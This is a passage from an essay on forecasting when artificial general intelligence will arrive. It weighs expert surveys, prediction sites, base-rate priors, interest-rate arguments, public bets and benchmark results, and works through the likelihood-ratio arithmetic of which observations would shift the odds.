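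Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because they seldom include dates. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, and he was roughly right about those. But he had also argued that strong players rely on a sense of the whole board that programs lacked, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion without one. Simon also misjudged chess. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

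More recent claims that a test was out of AI's reach have proved wrong sooner. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected the first FrontierMath problems to resist AI for at least several years. In less than two years, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of an even harder set. In October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard suggested an unfamiliar video game as a test that LLMs were sure to fail, and didn't expect rapid improvement at tasks where a model must act on its own. Within a year, Astra was playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people.

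These predictions are famous mostly because they failed, so nobody can use them to calculate how often either side is right. But the two sides seem to make different mistakes. The optimists were wrong about whole jobs, while the sceptics were wrong about particular tasks with clear rules. We would expect this if machines master well-defined tasks much sooner than the jobs that contain them.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, although their data didn't record who was an expert. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, later found that the reported similarity came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

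The clustering of dates doesn't depend on that mistake. If people in 1970 and 2010 both say "about twenty years", the phrase is poor evidence, because they would apparently say it whatever the state of the technology. Many forecasts made in late 2026 differ because they put AGI only one to five years away. They could still be wrong, but they are riskier predictions, and it will soon be possible to check them.

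### How researchers turn a survey into a date

A survey avoids relying on a few famous people. AI Impacts, a research group, has been asking AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. For its latest survey, it invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 emails, about 10% of the recipients answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

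Some respondents to the latest survey estimated when AI would be able to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. The equivalent dates were 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew on six publication venues instead of the two used in 2022, so those two surveys sampled somewhat different populations. The latest survey used the same six venues as the 2023 one, so the move from 2047 to 2042 is a cleaner comparison.

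Other respondents estimated when people could build machines to do any occupation, rather than any task, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every occupation.

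Nobody has fully explained the gap. One likely reason is that respondents to the second question already had hard cases in mind, because they had first thought about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two dates doesn't reflect a settled opinion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers from 2023 and notes that people cite the earlier date far more often.

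A smaller change in wording can also move the result by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Someone asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving may say 2045, but when asked for the chance of AGI by 2045, the same person may say 30%. The trend across surveys is better evidence than any single date because the wording stayed the same while the answers moved. The date for occupations has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098.

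Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the top AI companies. The AI Impacts survey, like the AAAI survey, probably includes too few company researchers, because their employers now publish less. This could bias its forecast dates in either direction, because company researchers see unreleased models but may have already believed human-level AI was near when they joined.

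A looser definition of AGI can lead researchers to say it already exists. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small, but it took place nearly two years after the AI Impacts survey, so its respondents had seen much better models.

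### A panel that reports its conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would meet a demanding definition of AGI: outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

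Both dates assume that AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%,$$

so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is later than 2050. (This is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

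Asking what the panel will agree on gives forecasters something definite to predict, but it can confuse readers. The institute had to correct an early report that presented predictions of the panel's votes as probabilities of events. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to choose a scenario hasn't given that scenario a 25% chance.

One of the panel's forecasts has already proved too low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at about 4 hours. The median expert also gave even odds that models would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, which is only double the Mythos Preview result. This is good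 evidence that the experts underestimated progress on software tests. It is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for AGI, because forecasters can underestimate progress on tests and still be right about jobs.

### Forecasts that change with the news

Surveys come out months or years after people answer them, but some forecasters update their predictions continually. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, the middle estimate for "weakly general AI" was August 2028 in late July 2026. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to and learn an old video game. The middle estimate for a harder question, which also requires the system to assemble a model car with a robot, was October 2032. Anyone can check whether a system has met these conditions, but a system that met them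 might still be unable to learn an office job.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by October 2026 he had cut this to two to three years. He thinks researchers still have to solve continual learning, memory and inconsistent reasoning, so his forecast depends on their doing so very soon. He has also admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change in his estimate reflects new evidence.

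The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in which AI systems speed up their own development until they far surpass people. By the time it came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

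*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. On a simple extrapolation from 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, the faster doubling alone brings the date forward by about 16 months. He had also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

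Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would. The group then looked at how much AI speeds up programming. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their approach again after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI's contribution to this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

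These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, as people who respond to evidence should. But the dates have moved by years within months, so the latest one deserves little weight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the same METR report, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Some people underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the normal pace in 2026. METR's plausible range started at 1.3, so his estimate was probably too low, though perhaps not by much.

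Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people making the most alarming forecasts as a small community and identifies the METR report as their most influential new evidence. If several forecasters shorten their timelines after reading the same report, their forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence. Sarma and colleagues make a better case for counting agreement as evidence, noting that surveys, prediction sites and computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods differ, but the people using them have watched the same models improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

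| Forecast | When made | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, tasks | December 2024 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, occupations | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
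| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | One system that passes a list of tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027, without a slowdown |

Differences in the third column explain much of the spread. But even people with the same definition and information disagree, and Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. An honest forecast should therefore cover a wide range. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

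### Starting from seventy years of failure

Another approach relies on how often people succeed at similar projects instead of on expert opinion. Tom Davidson developed it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He treats each year of AI research as an attempt that either produces AGI or fails. A forecaster chooses a probability of success for the first year, and each failed year then lowers the probability for the next.

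If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance after *n* failed years is 1 in 300 + *n*. AI research began as a field in 1956, so there have been 70 failed years and the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

$$\frac{369}{370} \times \frac{370}{371} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{369}{379},$$

because every number in between cancels. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

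Davidson settled on a figure near 1 in 300 after considering several reference classes, which are groups of past cases that might resemble AGI. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious field of science has set out to build. A forecaster who compares AGI with rarer events, such as inventions that transformed the whole economy, will choose a lower figure. The starting date is also a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks earlier methods were hopeless might count only from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

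| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 40% |

The starting date hardly matters if the first-year chance of success was low, because a few dozen years of failure would then be unsurprising. It matters a great deal in the last row, which uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for someone who knows nothing about the chance of success. That rule suits AGI badly because it assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which nobody in 1956 should have expected.

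Counting years also leaves out the growth in research effort. Suppose AI researchers do as much work in the next ten years as they did in the last seventy, and the chance of success depends on the amount of work. The next decade then counts as 70 attempts instead of 10, and the chance rises to 70/439, or about 16%. Davidson also did this kind of calculation, using either researchers or computing power to measure effort.

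All these figures deliberately leave out how capable present systems are, so they are only starting odds. A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't would raise the probability to 21%, and evidence 37 times as likely would raise it to about 50%. Specific evidence this strong should override the base rate.

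### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors lose money if they are badly wrong about the future, so their behaviour may be more informative than opinions with no money at stake. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, applies this idea to interest rates. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect the available information.

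People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand higher interest. A standard formula from economics expresses this as

$$r = \rho + \theta g,$$

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how strongly people prefer having money sooner, including any fear of not being alive to spend it, *g* is the expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected AGI to raise growth to 30% a year, it would be 31%.

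On the same assumptions, even a 10% chance of such growth in a particular year would raise expected growth for that year from 2% to 4.8%, and the interest rate from 3% to 5.8%. In early 2023, long-term real interest rates in the United States were between 1% and 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets weren't expecting AI to transform the world in the next few decades.

The low interest rates of 2023 would be strong evidence against near-term AGI if investors had studied the question, but many probably hadn't thought about it. Those who did believe in near-term AGI couldn't easily correct the price, because the bond market is enormous and a bet that pays off when everyone is dead or already rich isn't very attractive. Someone who thinks investors would have ignored AGI in 2023 whether or not it was near should give the low rates a likelihood ratio close to 1.

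The argument also applies only to AI that dramatically changes growth or survival. If companies took some years to learn to use AGI, interest rates might rise only a little. A rise would also be ambiguous, because governments and companies push rates up when they borrow heavily, for instance to build data centres.

### What could justify near-certainty?

In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, less likely than the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the presidency in 2028. But election forecasters can use polls and minor-party candidates' repeated losses under much the same rules, while AGI forecasters have no comparable record.

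If the first-year chance of AGI was 1 in 300, the probability of AGI in the seven years after 2025 was 7/375, or about 1.9%. To lower that to 0.1%, Bouchard needed evidence about 19 times as probable if AGI wasn't coming by 2032 as if it was. Bouchard's evidence was mostly that LLMs had weaknesses, such as learning slowly and handling unfamiliar problems badly. Many people who expected AGI by 2032 also thought the models of 2025 had those weaknesses, so observing them can't have been 19 times as probable if AGI wasn't coming by then as if it was. Some of the weaknesses have since shrunk.

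Bouchard also expressed upwards of 95% confidence in the figure, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it is too low. Suppose the chance of being wrong is the full 5%, and that AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving by 2032. That possibility alone contributes

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%,$$

which is five times the stated limit. A very low probability therefore requires near-certainty about the argument behind it as well as a strong argument.

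A probability below 0.1% would be reasonable for AGI arriving next Tuesday, since a 1 in 370 chance over a whole year is about 1 in 135,000 for a single day. It could also be reasonable for 2032 if somebody showed that AGI needs far more computing power than the world can build by then, or a component that takes ten years to make. Doubts about whether present methods are enough don't justify a probability that low, because researchers may find another method, and nobody knows how long that would take.

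Near-certainty that AGI will come soon is at least as hard to justify. To raise the probability of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 99%, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 3,700. Eight independent observations, each three times as probable if AGI is near, would be enough. But recent models' successes in mathematics, coding and games come from similar systems and training, so they are far from independent. A forecaster who starts at 16%, to allow for the growing effort, still needs a ratio above 500.

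## What observations would count for or against near-term AGI

Nobody has evidence strong enough to justify near-certainty about AGI, but people can decide now which future events should change their minds. The most useful events are described in advance, and believers and sceptics expect them with clearly different probabilities. Developers should not be able to produce the result just by training for the test, and outsiders should be able to see the result.

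ARC-AGI-3 met these conditions fairly well. When the best models still scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The scored games were private, and ARC Prize published the results when Astra succeeded about six months later.

Some sceptics count a failure on such tests as evidence against AGI but don't count a pass as evidence for it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one contributor argues that a system that fails ARC-AGI-2 isn't AGI, while a system that passes may not be AGI either. That reasoning is sound, but a pass still has to raise the probability that the system is AGI. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of being AGI, and thinks that AGI would certainly pass and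 that a lesser system would pass 30% of the time. After a pass, she should raise her estimate to 27%. Yarrow Bouchard says that even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system is AGI, which is true only if "show" means "prove".

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI systems would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins.

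Four of the tasks are things they would expect of an ordinary adult:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program. The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

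Developers may adapt a system to a task using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

The odds are better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. Brundage risked ten times as much, so he would have considered the terms fair only if he thought he had at least a 10 in 11 (91%) chance of winning. If Brundage's chance was any lower, the terms favoured Marcus, who could therefore have accepted them even if he expected to lose. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

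A win for Brundage would be better evidence that AGI has arrived than a win for Marcus would be that it hasn't. Both men agree that a Brundage win would be strong evidence that AI has become general. But Marcus could win even if a machine matched an ordinary adult at nearly everything, because a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four, and most people can't do things like write a Pulitzer-quality book. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

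In a September 2026 post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His claim depends on reading the tasks strictly. The year's many computer-checked proofs show much of the skill that the mathematical task requires, but a note to the bet suggests requiring one program to translate 20 papers from different fields. A scientific discovery counts only if people had little or no part in it, so joint work by a scientist and a model wouldn't qualify. *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. The judges have broad discretion and may take months, so the result might not be known until well into 2028.

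*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers predictions that can be checked sooner. In January its author listed five things that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Of the easier five, AI had by mid-August clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple story game. Of the harder five, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a readable paper. It hadn't organised a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody could find a documented case of it organising a child's birthday party.

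The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but noted that easily specified tasks tend to suit AI. The scoring relied heavily on two AI models, which gave different answers on whether an AI had organised a party. One answer was that this had probably happened somewhere without anybody reporting it. An independent judge would have been better, but readers can use the stated probabilities to see where the author was wrong.

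### What two opposing groups both expected

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will change the world much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* does. At a workshop in July 2025, participants spent two days looking for predictions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and found none. Asterisk published the two sides' joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November.

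Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group both thought AI could outscore experts on nearly all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3. Neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, so neither outcome would give either group much reason to change its mind. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 was much stronger evidence against Bouchard's view.

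They also agreed that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They meant systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, which is a higher standard than AGI. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science already looks doubtful, at least for mathematics, after Claude's August 2026 finding about the zeta function, so both groups may have been too cautious on this point.

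They disagree about later years. The *AI 2027* group thought failures like the botched booking would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. If in 2032 an AI assistant is as reliable as a travel agent, that would support the *AI 2027* group's view. If assistants still sometimes book the wrong city in 2036, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's.

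Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will begin within 2 to 10 years. The project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so evidence that distinguishes the two views may appear within the next year, sooner than either group thought likely at the workshop.

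### A prediction about material that is always new

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is secret and constantly renewed. They give no date and don't specify how badly the machines have to fail, but an evaluator could supply both. Each month she could write new tasks, give them to models and skilled people on the same day, and publish both sets of results. If the models matched the people for two years, the prediction would have failed. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change monthly and tests that generate their questions only when a model takes them.

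Updating a test also keeps it useful. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that a benchmark can take so long to build that models master it before it is finished. It predicts that if progress continues, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities.

But Landgrebe and Smith make their prediction hard to test. They are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliability in changing conditions without developers optimising for it. If they are right, they could attribute any success to optimisation while still counting every failure in their favour. To avoid this, they would need to name in advance a test whose results they would accept.

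### Tests that Astra had not taken

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950 and concluded that no empirical test is generally accepted. AGI Society listed Astra's scores on several modern benchmarks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

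It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which a program passes by creating something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors, but someone would have to run the tests to find out.

Other tests in the comparison go well beyond answering questions. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*), requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. None of the scores in AGI Society's summary of the evidence for Astra comes from either test. The comparison also includes the Marcus-Brundage tasks, which Marcus was still hoping someone would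 try on Astra.

A test that nobody has run leaves a gap in any argument that Astra is AGI, though it isn't evidence against Astra. The employment test matters more here than the coffee test, which a machine might fail only because its robot hands were clumsy. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a useful variation in which a judge designs any experience she likes and keeps it secret beforehand from both the AI and its human competitor. She could choose a month of training for an unfamiliar job.

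According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the researcher Toby Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. If he is right, people will have to rely on several different observations.

### Eight observations to watch for

The table compares what to expect if AGI is less than ten years away with what to expect if it is further off.

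| Observation | If AGI is near | If AGI is further off | Claim it bears on | Seen by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system learns an unfamiliar office job over a month and retains what it learned | Likely by about 2030 | Unlikely by then | Method and date | No |
| Agents do varied paid work unsupervised, with serious errors as rare as a professional's | Errors fall to the human rate | Average work improves, but bad errors persist | Method and date | No |
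| An agent organises a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish | Likely within a few years | A person still has to take over | Date | Not by August |
| Models match skilled people on secret tasks that change every month | Yes, month after month | Scores drop when the kind of task changes | Buildability and method | Partly, on ARC-AGI-3's fixed set of private games |
| Training compute rises tenfold, but results on new and varied tasks barely improve | Unlikely | Quite likely at some point | Method | No |
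| AI research runs at several times its old pace for years, by more than extra spending explains | Likely | Any speed-up soon fades | Date | Partly: METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic |
| Long-term real interest rates jump when companies release new models | Likely if investors recognise what is coming | Little change | Date | No |
| Scientists find that human thinking depends on a process no digital computer can approximate | Very unlikely | Possible | Possibility, for digital computers | No |

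Evidence about whether larger versions of today's models would be enough for AGI affects estimates of when it will arrive only indirectly. For example, if a system with a completely new design learned an office job, that would make near-term AGI more likely without showing that larger versions of today's models were enough.

**Learning a job** would be strong evidence. Suppose someone gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance. She thinks that an AI system has a 50% chance of learning a job in this way by the end of 2028 if AGI is that near, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Success would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise her probability to 71%. If the deadline passed without a success, the ratio would be

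$$\frac{1 - 0.50}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.53,$$

and her probability would fall to about 12%.

**A stalled trend** would be strong evidence against near-term AGI. Suppose she gives a stall in the next two years a 5% chance if AGI is near and a 25% chance if it isn't. A stall would then have a likelihood ratio of one fifth and cut her probability of near-term AGI from 20% to about 5%. Two more years of steady progress would have a ratio of 0.95/0.75 and raise it only to 24%. These probabilities are only illustrations, but anyone who writes down their own beforehand will find it harder to change them after seeing the result. The slowdown before GPT-5 wouldn't have counted as a stall, because training compute hadn't risen tenfold.

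It takes many trials to show that an agent can do **unsupervised work** reliably. An agent that made a serious error in 1% of jobs would get through 300 jobs without one only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean jobs would be good evidence that its true error rate was below 1%. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend studying a few long, messy tasks closely, because benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice. In their first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to step in for one of them. This single trial shows that agents can do such work, but gives little idea of how often they would succeed.

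Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects reliability to remain a problem, predicting "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". In a minor example, the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

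**Faster AI research** is the observation that changed most in 2026. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* group had earlier estimated that AI was contributing only 17% as much to its own development as they had predicted for that point. By November, they calculated that this contribution was five months ahead of their scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or completes multi-week software projects by itself. However, automating half the work can at most double its speed, so a sustained, growing speed-up would be better evidence than passing the 50% mark once.

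**Interest rates**, adjusted for inflation, have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but Halperin attributes part of this to AI companies' enormous investments. A change within days of a model's release is easier to interpret, because governments and companies rarely change their borrowing plans that quickly. According to Roytburg, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major releases. Halperin takes this to mean that the releases disappointed investors. Investors' beliefs are evidence about AGI only to the extent that investors know something about it.

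### Why four good scores may be one piece of evidence

When a company announces that a new model has improved on four benchmarks, the improvements may have a single cause. Suppose the company has a new training method that has a 90% chance of working well on checkable tasks if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it isn't. Each benchmark score has a 95% chance of rising sharply if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

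One sharp rise then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 1.42.$$

Someone who treated the four rises as independent would multiply this ratio by itself four times and get about 4, which would take her from 20% to 50%. But after the first rise she can already be fairly sure that the method works, so she should expect the others. The correct ratio for all four together is

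$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95^4 + 0.1 \times 0.1^4}{0.6 \times 0.95^4 + 0.4 \times 0.1^4} \approx 1.5,$$

which takes her only to 27%. A hundred more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't take her any further, because they could only confirm that the method works, and that has a ratio of 0.9/0.6.

She would learn more from a result that the new method doesn't already lead her to expect. If the same model also organised a wedding, that would be largely separate evidence, because a program can't check the answer and other people keep changing their minds. A success by another company with a different method would also help, though less if the two companies had copied each other's ideas.

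### What none of these observations could settle

No experiment can decide which definition of AGI people should use, and no number of failures can prove that nobody will ever build AGI.

The observations also couldn't establish whether a machine was conscious. Two people could agree on every test result in the table and still disagree about whether the machine felt anything. Asking the machine wouldn't help, because developers can train a model to claim or deny that it is conscious, and either answer would reflect the training.

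Looking inside a machine would help only if someone had the right theory of consciousness. Researchers can study which brain processes accompany the experiences people report and look for similar processes in a machine. But in a living brain the computation and the chemistry always occur together, so these studies can't show whether Chalmers or Seth is right about which one matters. Replacing a woman's neurons one by one wouldn't show it either, because she would give the same answers about her experience whichever of them was right.
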